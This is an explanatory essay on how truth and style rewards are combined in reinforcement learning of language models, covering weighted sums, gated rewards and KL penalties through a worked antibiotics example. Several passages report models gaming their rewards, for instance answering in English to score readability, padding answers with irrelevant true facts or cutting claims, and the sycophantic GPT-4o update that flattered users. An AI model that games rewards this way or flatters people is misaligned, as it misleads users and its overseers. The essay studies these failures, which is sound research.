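# Truthfulness as a hard constraint or an adjustable weight in language model training

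## How a model is trained on truth and style at the same time

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. To turn such a model into an assistant, companies train it on large amounts of text and on example conversations, then usually add reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually want answers to be correct and also to have other qualities, such as being short, friendly, or detailed, so they compute several scores and have to combine them before the algorithm can use them.

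The rule for combining the truth and style scores matters most when they disagree. Only some rules let a kind falsehood outscore a blunt truth. Many people want truthfulness to be non-negotiable in an assistant, but it is not obvious which rules achieve that, or even what "non-negotiable" would mean for a system that samples its answers from probabilities.

There is some evidence that training a model on style can make it less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to imitate replies rewritten in a warmer tone. The chance of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When they trained three of the models on cold, neutral rewrites instead, errors changed little or fell. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat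 for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the cause. They trained on similar conversations in their original tone and found declines about as large as with the warm versions, or larger, so they mostly blame the mismatch between chatty training data and factual test questions. Neither of these experiments used a reward. Shi and colleagues also did one small reinforcement learning run on a single model, with a reward centred on empathy, and found that empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell. That run is the closest to the subject of this section, but a single run is limited evidence.

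### A question with four answers

Someone with a cold asks a language model, "Will antibiotics cure my cold?" The correct answer is no, because colds are caused by viruses and antibiotics don't work against viruses, according to the CDC's guidance page *Manage Common Cold*. Suppose the model can give only four answers. One checker gives each answer a truth score for factual correctness, and another gives it a style score, which here measures warmth.

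| Answer | Possible wording | Truth score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true | "No. Antibiotics don't act on cold viruses." | 1 | 0.4 |
| Warm true | "Sorry you feel so rotten. Antibiotics won't help, but rest and fluids might." | 1 | 0.6 |
| Warm false | "You poor thing! Yes, antibiotics will clear that right up." | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | 1 | 0 |

The scores are invented. The choice that matters most is giving the false answer the best style score, which seems realistic enough because a false answer can be exactly what the user hopes to hear. Before training, the model gives each answer a probability of 1/4, so its false-answer rate, the share of answers that contain a false claim, starts at 25%.

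### Sampling, scoring, updating

Training repeats a short cycle. The trainer gives the model a prompt and samples several answers, and the scoring procedure assigns each answer a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make higher-reward answers more likely and lower-reward ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

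*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes and uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm in which an answer counts as better if it earns more than its group's average reward. The algorithm subtracts that average from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains each of the four answers once and truth is the only reward. The average is 0.75, so the three true answers are 0.25 above it and the false one is 0.75 below, and the update pushes mainly against the false one. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the differences are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

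Unchecked, this cycle tends to go wrong, because scoring procedures make mistakes and training finds the answers that exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model. The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it was before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

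KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt and the sum runs over all answers y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model gives little probability. The trainer chooses a strength β and maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Choosing β involves a trade-off. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a β of 0.001 let the policy drift into very short answers with few claims that could be wrong and little useful information, while a β of 0.003 prevented this. But *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty, while preserving factuality, holds back progress in mathematical reasoning because it grows without limit for steps that the reference model would almost never take. *LANG* (2026), a recipe for reasoning in several languages, drops the penalty by setting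 β to zero and describes this as common practice. The formula that follows requires β to be above zero.

### The ideal solution

For any reward r and any positive β, exactly one policy maximizes the objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a very short proof. For any policy π, some rearranging shows that the objective equals

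β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. Its KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π*. This result is much older than language models. Physicists know its form as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In the antibiotics example, suppose β = 0.5. The four reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the style score is the only reward, the warm false answer has a probability of 53.0%, the warm true one 23.8%, the plain true one 16.0% and "I don't know" 7.2%. If the truth score is the only reward, each of the three true answers has a probability of 31.9% and the false one 4.3%.

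Even when the reward is for truth alone, the KL penalty leaves the ideal policy with some probability of giving the false answer. A policy that never gives the false answer and splits its probability evenly among the other three has an average truth score of 1, against 0.957 for the ideal policy, but its penalty is 0.144, against 0.079. Its objective is therefore lower, at 0.856 against 0.878. A smaller β quickly reduces the probability of the false answer (to about 1 in 66,000 at β = 0.1), but no finite reward brings it to zero as long as β is positive and the reference model gives the false answer some probability.

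With a real model, nobody can list all possible answers and apply the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the policy instead repeatedly samples answers, receives rewards and updates. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add that a neural network may not be able to reach the ideal distribution. The formula therefore gives the ideal distribution for a given reward, but an actual training run can end with a different one.

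### Scoring truth

For a short factual question, a grader can compare the answer with a known one and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The trainer then assigns a reward to each mark. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, and *KARL* (2026) discusses the same scale. KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026).

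Long answers have no single known answer to match. The usual method is to have a language model split the text into separate claims and check each one against search results. If the evidence supports S claims out of T, the truth score is S/T. A policy can raise this share simply by claiming less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this problem and added two further terms, so that their reward became

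S/(T+1) + λ · log(1+S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

Their λ and μ are fixed weights. The middle term rewards detail, and the last rewards relevance and general quality. They included the last term because, in an early experiment, a policy with little information about the lawyer Leon Wildes filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. The term does not seem to fully prevent this. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this kind of reward, and 36% of its biographies still contained claims that were true but irrelevant.

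Chen, Asai and colleagues score the whole answer at once instead of counting claims. Their checker compares the answer with documents from the web and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so a single error leaves an otherwise good answer with no reward. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, the share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. With a reward based on the share of supported claims, it fell to 40.6%.

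There is reason to be cautious about such gains. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods, not including the whole-answer check, on a common base model. They found no significant improvement over that model on any of their four test sets, with two exceptions on long answers. The checkers also make errors, which the antibiotics example does not yet include.

The example scores the answer as a whole, so "I don't know" gets full marks for truth because it makes no claim on the question that could be false. This choice also has a practical benefit. If abstentions and false answers both scored 0, the model could only gain by guessing, and *TruthRL* found that such a reward almost eliminated abstention. However, this method gives the same truth score to a helpful correct answer and a refusal to commit. Only the style score separates them in the example, and how much an abstention should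 earn is a question about helpfulness.

A truth score measures whether a statement is correct, not whether it is sincere. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only, or almost only, what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A system can therefore be honest but mistaken, or dishonest without saying anything false, as Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward point out in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026). Most of the experiments on rewards measure correctness. So do many tests with "honesty" in their name, according to Ren, Agarwal and colleagues in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025).

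### Scoring style

Length is easy to score because a program can count words, but other qualities need a judge. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a trained model to rate how closely a story resembles a given author's prose. For qualities such as warmth, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and have them pick one. They then fit a reward model R, assuming that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

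Comparisons suit empathy because, as Shi and colleagues found, people give it very different absolute ratings but tend to agree on which of two answers to a question has more of it. Automatic judges vary a good deal in how often they match people's choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them on 80% of pairs, four small evaluators that Shi and colleagues trained for the purpose matched them on 70 to 78%, and an older automatic warmth score matched them on 31%.

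A style score of 0.6 means little in itself, because another judge might have spread the same answers over a wider range. A guarantee of truthfulness that requires style scores to stay below some limit therefore relies on a number that nobody has measured very well.

### What "non-negotiable" could mean

Someone who wants truthfulness to be non-negotiable could be asking for any of these:

- Ranking: no change to the weight on style ever makes a false answer score best.
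- Average: the false-answer rate stays under a stated limit, such as 5%.
- Every answer: no single answer is false.

Even in the small example, training can meet some of the demands and fail others. With truth as the only reward, the false answer always has the lowest score, which meets the demand on ranking. The false-answer rate is 4.3%, which is within a limit of 5% but above a limit of 1%. The demand on every answer fails because some answers are still false. A model can also meet a limit on the average with a bad ranking. Suppose the reference model gave the false answer only 0.1% of the time, and the reward then scored it one point above all the others. At β = 0.5, its probability would still end up below 1% because the reference model gave it so rarely.

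Developers have four main ways to combine the truth and style scores. A weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization, multiplies each score by its own weight and adds the results. A gated reward counts the style score only if the truth score reaches a threshold, as in *Think Right* (2025), where only correct answers get a bonus for brevity. Strict priority, or lexicographic order, uses style only to choose between answers or policies that are equal in truth. A constraint sets a minimum level of truthfulness and maximizes the other rewards among policies that meet it. This typically involves a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that rises during training while the policy violates the requirement and falls when the policy exceeds it.

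## Adding truth and style together with weights

The weighted sum is the simplest of the four methods and probably the most common. For truth and style, the formula is:

reward = a · truth score + b · style score

Here *a* is the truth weight and *b* is the style weight. A developer with more than two scores adds more terms. *SAW* (2026) describes fixed weights as standard practice when language models learn from several rewards.

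### The price of a false answer

If truth has weight a and style has weight b, one point of truth is worth a/b points of style. A false answer outscores a true one when its lead in style, times b, exceeds its deficit in truth, times a. In the antibiotics example, the warm false answer is 0.4 ahead of the warm true one in style and 1 behind in truth. With a truth weight of 1, the false answer scores best when the style weight is above 2.5, because 0.4b is then greater than 1.

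The table gives each answer's total reward at a truth weight of 1, and the false-answer rate of the ideal policy at β = 0.5.

| Style weight | Plain true | Warm true | Warm false | Abstention | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 30.3% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 41.4% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3 | 1 | 52.9% |

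The last column comes from the formula in the previous section. At a style weight of 1, dividing the rewards by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 16.4 for the plain true answer, 24.5 for the warm true one, and 7.4 each for the false answer and the abstention. These add up to about 55.8, so the false answer's share is 13.3%. At a style weight of 3, the four numbers, in the same order, are 81.5, 270.4, 403.4 and 7.4, and the false answer's share is 403.4 out of 762.7, or 52.9%.

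The false-answer rate climbs steadily as the style weight increases, without a jump at 2.5. It passes 5% at a style weight of only about 0.12. At a style weight of 2, the warm true answer still has the highest reward, but the policy gives the false answer 30.3% of the time, more often than before training. A weaker KL penalty makes the change much sharper. With β = 0.1, the rate is 0.2% at a style weight of 1 and 88% at a style weight of 3. A product that always gave the most probable answer would switch from the warm true answer to the warm false one at exactly 2.5.

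Adding weighted truth and style scores can give a developer a limited guarantee. If truth scores are 0 or 1 and style scores stay between 0 and 1, a truth weight larger than the style weight ensures that every true answer outscores every false one. But this guarantee can fail if someone raises the style weight without raising the truth weight. A weighted sum with a fixed truth weight therefore can't meet the ranking requirement, which must hold at every style weight.

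Training also builds the exchange rate between truth and style into the model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) lists truthfulness and style among the criteria that developers combine in this way, and shows that a model trained on one set of weights with a weak KL penalty does worse when judged by another set. In the example, even at β = 0.5, the policy trained with a style weight of 3 earns an average reward of 1.26 when scored with a style weight of 1, while the policy trained with a style weight of 1 earns 1.38.

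### Why the stated weight can mislead

So far the weights have reflected how much truth and style each count toward the total, but in a real training run they often don't, most obviously because scores come in arbitrary units. If the judge in the example marked warmth out of 10 instead of out of 1, the false answer would score best from a style weight of 0.25 upward, even though the answers were the same.

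The spread of the scores matters too, because the algorithm learns from differences between answers. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect in Group Relative Policy Optimization when the trainer adds the rewards together. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between one reward and the learning signal equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would then have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with that signal, so the model would learn almost entirely from the second.

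Something similar happened in translation from English to Japanese, where one reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the plain sum of the two rewards raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

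Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing each reward by its own spread within the group before adding. The same Llama model then improved slightly on both scores, and the judge preferred it 68.8% of the time. But the fix also makes the effective weight of style relative to truth change during training. When the four answers in the antibiotics example are equally likely, equal weights after rescaling act like a style weight of 1.2 against a truth weight of 1. Once the false-answer rate is down to 4.3%, with the other three answers equally likely, they act like a style weight of 0.73, a shift that favours truth here but that no developer chose.

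The best way to measure spread isn't obvious. *SAW* uses the standard deviation divided by the mean, which stays the same if a judge multiplies every mark by 10. In the example, truth has the larger standard deviation (0.43 against 0.36), but style has the larger ratio (0.72 against 0.58).

Some rewards are also easier to earn than others. A model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to be right, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that cutting the weight on a length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. Competition between rewards can also reduce accuracy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The model ended at 53.5% correct when accuracy was the only reward.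 When it was trained on the weighted sum of all three, its accuracy rose to about 50% and then fell to 35.9%, still well above where it started.

Their explanation starts from covariance, which is positive when answers that score high on one measure also tend to score high on another. For a small update, the change in an objective's average is proportional to the covariance between that objective's reward and the weighted sum. In the antibiotics example before training, the covariance between truth and the sum is 0.1875a − 0.125b, where a is the truth weight and b is the style weight. With a truth weight of 1, the covariance is negative when the style weight is above 1.5. The first updates then make the model less truthful, even though the false answer doesn't score best until the style weight reaches 2.5.

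This law covers only one small step at a time, and Lu and Jiang acknowledge its limits. In the maths experiment, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The result also depends heavily on the model. On a newer model of similar size, most of the more elaborate methods they tried improved all three objectives together, and only the plain weighted sum still lost accuracy. In a test on news articles, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4. They became more faithful to the article but covered almost nothing in it.

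Raising the weight on truth sometimes works. Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. In the maths experiment, it increased the accuracy weight to 74% of the total and raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, though answers became somewhat less concise. But Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) got the opposite result in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained models to draw business process diagrams from written descriptions. Equal weights did best across 48 configurations. Putting more weight on one kind of quality failed to improve it and could make the model collapse into producing poor diagrams. Drawing diagrams is very different from answering factual questions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that doubling the weight on truth will make a model more truthful.

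### Which averages can weights reach?

Every policy can be plotted on a graph by its average truth score and average style score. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The points for all such policies form the frontier of achievable averages. No policy lies beyond this frontier, and moving along it to a higher style score always lowers the truth score.

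This paragraph sets the KL penalty aside. A policy that always gives the warm true answer averages 1 for truth and 0.6 for style, and one that always gives the warm false answer averages 0 for truth and 1 for style. A policy that gives the false answer with probability p, and the warm true one otherwise, averages 1 − p for truth and 0.6 + 0.4p for style. As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line between the two points, and in the example that line is the whole frontier.

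Choosing at random between any two policies likewise gives averages on the line joining their points. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses this fact to show that some mixture beats any policy whose averages lie beneath the frontier.

Convexity doesn't make weights a precise control. Along the line in the example, the weighted sum is

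1 + 0.6b + p · (0.4b − 1).

The best p is 0 when b is below 2.5 and 1 when b is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, every value of p ties, so no style weight makes a false-answer rate of, say, 5% the only best choice. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which all the points on a flat face of the frontier can tie for one set of weights, and a small change in the weights can then cause an abrupt switch.

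The KL penalty removes the ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that if each objective includes such a penalty, every choice of weights has exactly one best policy, and every point on the frontier can be reached by some choice of weights. The paper also describes how equal changes in weight can move the policy unequal distances along the frontier. The same happens in the table above, where raising the style weight from 0 to 1 adds about 9 percentage points to the false-answer rate and raising it from 2 to 3 adds about 23.

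All of this assumes that the model can randomize freely between answers. Suppose instead that it must always give the same answer to a question, and that it has a fifth option, a vague half-truth with a truth score of 0.5 and a style score of 0.7. No other single answer beats it on both scores, so it is Pareto optimal among single answers. But it outscores the warm true answer only if the style weight is above 5, and the warm false one only if the weight is below 1.67, so no weight selects it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example of the same failure for policies that can't randomize, and note that weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy when randomizing is allowed.

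Weighted sums may still miss some solutions even though language models randomize by sampling their answers. *One Model for All* (2026) warns that this often happens where the frontier is not convex, and *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) attributes irregular results in a language model experiment to the non-convexity of neural networks. Both claims are compatible with the convexity argument, which applies to policies that a trainer can mix at will. A single network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the mixture, but a company could still run two models and choose between them at random for each question.

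Tossing a coin between the warm true answer and the warm false one gives average scores of 0.5 for truth and 0.8 for style. That beats the half-truth, but it means telling half the people who ask that antibiotics will cure their cold. A frontier of average scores is therefore the wrong guide for someone who cares whether each answer is true.

### A weighted sum for long factual answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use weights to balance truthfulness against completeness. To keep the model from simply claiming less, they also reward it for stating facts that it already knows. Their objective is

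recall of known facts + λ · truthfulness,

where λ is a fixed weight, unlike the multiplier in a constraint, which has the same symbol.

To find which facts the original model can already state correctly, the researchers sample eight of its answers to each question, split them into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. After some filtering, the supported claims become a checklist for that question, which averages about 11 items for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also train a small scoring model on the supported and refuted claims. During reinforcement learning, recall is the share of the checklist that an answer covers, and truthfulness is the average score that the small model gives to the answer's claims. An answer with no claims gets 0 for truthfulness, so abstaining isn't rewarded, unlike in the antibiotics example.

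The reward used in training splits the checklist part into two terms, one for recall and one for precision, which is the share of attempted checklist items that the answer gets right. The weights on recall, precision and truthfulness add up to 1, and smaller terms cover general quality, length and format. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model as more weight moved to truthfulness. The figures for supported claims and recall come from the LongWiki test, where recall measures how close an answer gets to 32 supported facts. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the answer to the original model's on the LongFact test.

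| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Supported claims | Recall | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 49.0% | 0.695 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9% | 0.434 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 0.369 | 36.8% |

Li and colleagues chose the weights in the middle row. The resulting model has a higher share of supported claims and higher recall than the original model, which had 43.5% and 0.661, so in this range the weighted sum improved truthfulness without making answers less complete. With truthfulness as the only factual reward, 27.6% of claims lacked support, and Li and colleagues accepted 44.8% in return for much fuller answers. (Some unsupported claims may be true, since the checker relies on what it can find.) Recall drops sharply between the third and fourth rows, but the weight on recall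 falls to zero just as the weight on truthfulness rises, so either change could be responsible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of reward weighting going wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI saw there was a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

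The fullest account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). It explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their "relative weighting" shapes the result. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

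In the running example, this can happen without anyone lowering the truth weight. With both weights at 1, the warm true answer has a reward of 1.6 and the warm false one has a reward of 1. Suppose a third score is added for user approval. If the false answer's weighted approval score is more than 0.6 higher than the true answer's, the false answer gets the highest total reward even though the weights on truth and style haven't changed, because the effect of each weight depends on the other terms in the sum.

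OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed the release, and the company released the update.

The episode is weaker evidence about truth weights than it may look. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the formula, and it didn't say that the weakened signal measured truth. Sycophancy overlaps with falsehood, but a model can flatter someone or encourage a rash decision without making a false claim. OpenAI also didn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so it's uncertain how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. The episode does establish fairly well that a large developer can upset the balance between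 its rewards by adding a plausible new one, and not notice until the model has reached the public.

### The case for weights

One advantage of a weighted sum is that a best policy exists for any finite weights and positive β, and a small change in the weights changes that policy only slightly. A strict requirement can be impossible to meet. For example, a model may be able to keep false answers to hard questions below 1% only by declining to answer most of them, and if the rules also forbid that, no acceptable policy exists.

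Weights also make the trade-off explicit. Someone who reads "truth weight 1, style weight 3" can work out that a third of a point of style offsets the loss of one point of truth, and can object. Developers who avoid stating an exchange rate may still end up with one, since even a constraint usually works through a weight that the algorithm sets. The objections in this section about scale, spread and difficulty reduce this advantage, because the stated rate may not be the effective one. He and Maghsudi add that the choice of weights is often subjective and that results are sensitive to it. They propose a method that computes the weights during training, but when Lu and Jiang tried it on their maths problems, the model failed to learn.

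The most serious argument for weights is that some errors matter very little. Suppose an answer about colds explains what to do, what to avoid and when to see a doctor, but one of its 20 claims gives the wrong year for penicillin's discovery. If the truth score is the share of correct claims, the answer gets 0.95. With equal weights, it beats a fully accurate but less helpful answer if its score for everything else is more than 0.05 higher. Most people would probably agree with that ranking, but a rule that always ranks answers with false claims below answers without them would reverse it.

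But the share of correct claims would also be 0.95 if the one error were in the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. No choice of weights can separate the two answers, because their truth scores are the same. Accepting trivial errors while rejecting dangerous ones would require a truth score that measures how much each error matters, which is harder for a checker than deciding whether a claim is true.

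## Paying for style only when the answer is correct

In a weighted sum, enough style can make up for a false claim. A gated reward prevents this by ignoring the style score unless the truth score reaches a threshold, t. With a truth weight of 1 and a style weight of b, the formula is:

reward = truth score + b · style score, if the truth score is at least t

reward = truth score, otherwise

When truth scores are always 0 or 1 and t is 1, both lines fit into one:

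reward = truth · (1 + b · style)

In the antibiotics example, the warm false answer has a truth score of 0, so its reward is 0 however warm it is. The table gives the ideal policy's probabilities at β = 0.5 and, for comparison, the false-answer rate under the weighted sum.

| Style weight | Plain true | Warm true | Abstention | Warm false | Warm false, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
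| 1 | 33.3% | 49.7% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 28.9% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 75.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 52.9% |

In the weighted sum, raising the style weight helps the false answer most because it has the best style. With the gate, the same change doesn't affect the false answer's score but raises the scores of the two true answers that have any warmth, so their lead over the false answer grows. Their scores also rise relative to "I don't know", which has a style score of 0.

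This holds for any question and any positive β. If style scores are never negative, raising the style weight can only raise the rewards of true answers, so the ideal policy never gives false answers more often than it would with a reward for truth alone. The gate also satisfies the ranking requirement, since no style weight can make a false answer rank first. It can't guarantee that every answer is true, because the KL penalty still leaves the false answer some probability.

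The condition about negative scores matters in practice because developers often write style rewards as penalties. If a correct answer earns 1 minus a length penalty, and the penalty can exceed 1, a long correct answer can score below a wrong one. A model could then lose reward by being right more often, so Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, require the style part of their gated reward to be positive.

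### NVIDIA's experiment with correctness and length

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared a gate directly with ordinary weights in *GDPO* (January 2026). They trained models on 40,000 competition maths problems, giving each answer one point for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

They first showed that adding the two points loses information in Group Relative Policy Optimization. Suppose the trainer samples two answers to a problem, each with a total of 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread turns totals of 0 and 1 into −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 also become −0.71 and 0.71, so an answer that is both correct and short gets no more credit than one that is only short. GDPO normalizes each score separately before adding them, much as Ichihara and colleagues do, and then normalizes the results again across the whole batch. Before that last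 step, totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41.

Separate normalization doesn't break every tie. If two answers are correct but too long, and a third is short but wrong, all three have a total of 1. With equal weights, the two normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel out, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO can handle. A gate breaks the tie, because the short wrong answer then earns nothing. Separate normalization may also be unreliable in other ways. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, calls GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed" in a chapter title.

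When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Their 7-billion-parameter model began with 55.4% accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit. After training with GDPO on the equally weighted rewards, only 0.2% of its answers were too long, but accuracy had fallen to 53.1%.

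The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried four weights, first with the ordinary length reward and then with a gated one that paid for brevity only if the answer was correct. These are the AIME results with GDPO:

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Too long, no gate | Accuracy, gated | Too long, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
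| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, only the last cut, to 0.25, clearly raised the share of long answers. Adding the gate at full weight improved accuracy more than any of these cuts and left the model more accurate than before training, but 12.3% of its answers were too long. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is weak evidence by itself, but average accuracy across five maths tests also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

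Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights had more predictable effects after gating. With the ordinary algorithm instead of GDPO, the share of AIME answers over the length limit rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25. With GDPO, the share also rose at every step, but almost all of the increase came at the first. A developer who wanted 20% of answers to be over the limit would still have had to search for the right weight.

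### How a gated reward can reduce accuracy

Accuracy still depended on the length weight in some of the gated runs. With the ordinary algorithm, it rose from 53.3% to 56.8% as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25. This is compatible with the guarantee that a higher style weight can't make the ideal policy less truthful, because the guarantee assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. A real model often can't predict which of its answers will be correct, and it learns a general way of working instead, such as reasoning briefly or at length.

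The average gated reward is the share of correct answers multiplied by the average reward for a correct answer. Suppose a model that reasons at length is right 60% of the time but always exceeds the limit, so it averages 0.6. If it reasons briefly, it is right 50% of the time and always stays within the limit, so it averages 0.5 · (1 + b), where b is the length weight. Brief reasoning therefore scores higher whenever b is above 0.2, even though no wrong answer outscores a correct one.

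A much larger loss of this kind appears in Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They tested a gated length penalty, designed by Arora and Zanette, that applies only to correct answers and is too small to push any of them below a wrong one. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, accuracy was 87.2% without a length penalty, 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.01, and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2. Accuracy on AIME barely changed. When one of the penalized models had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i. (The correct answer is −2 + 7i.)

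Li, Lou and colleagues blame the way this method measures excess length, which is relative to the spread of lengths in the group. Answers to easy questions tend to be about equally long, so a few extra tokens can incur a large penalty. Group normalization probably adds to the problem. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of style, and dividing by the spread of those rewards makes even a tiny style weight count as much as a large one. For two correct answers that differ in style, a weight of 0.01 and a weight of 3 both produce normalized rewards of −0.71 and 0.71. In their own method, Li, Lou and colleagues leave groups in which every answer is correct out of training.

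Normalization can also weaken the penalty for falsehood. Suppose a group contains each of the four antibiotics answers once. With truth as the only reward, the false answer's normalized score is −1.5 and the score for the abstention, "I don't know", is 0.5. With the gated reward and a style weight of 3, these scores become −1.2 and −0.4. The algorithm then discourages the false answer less, and it also discourages the abstention, even though the abstention is truthful.

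### Questions that the model always gets wrong

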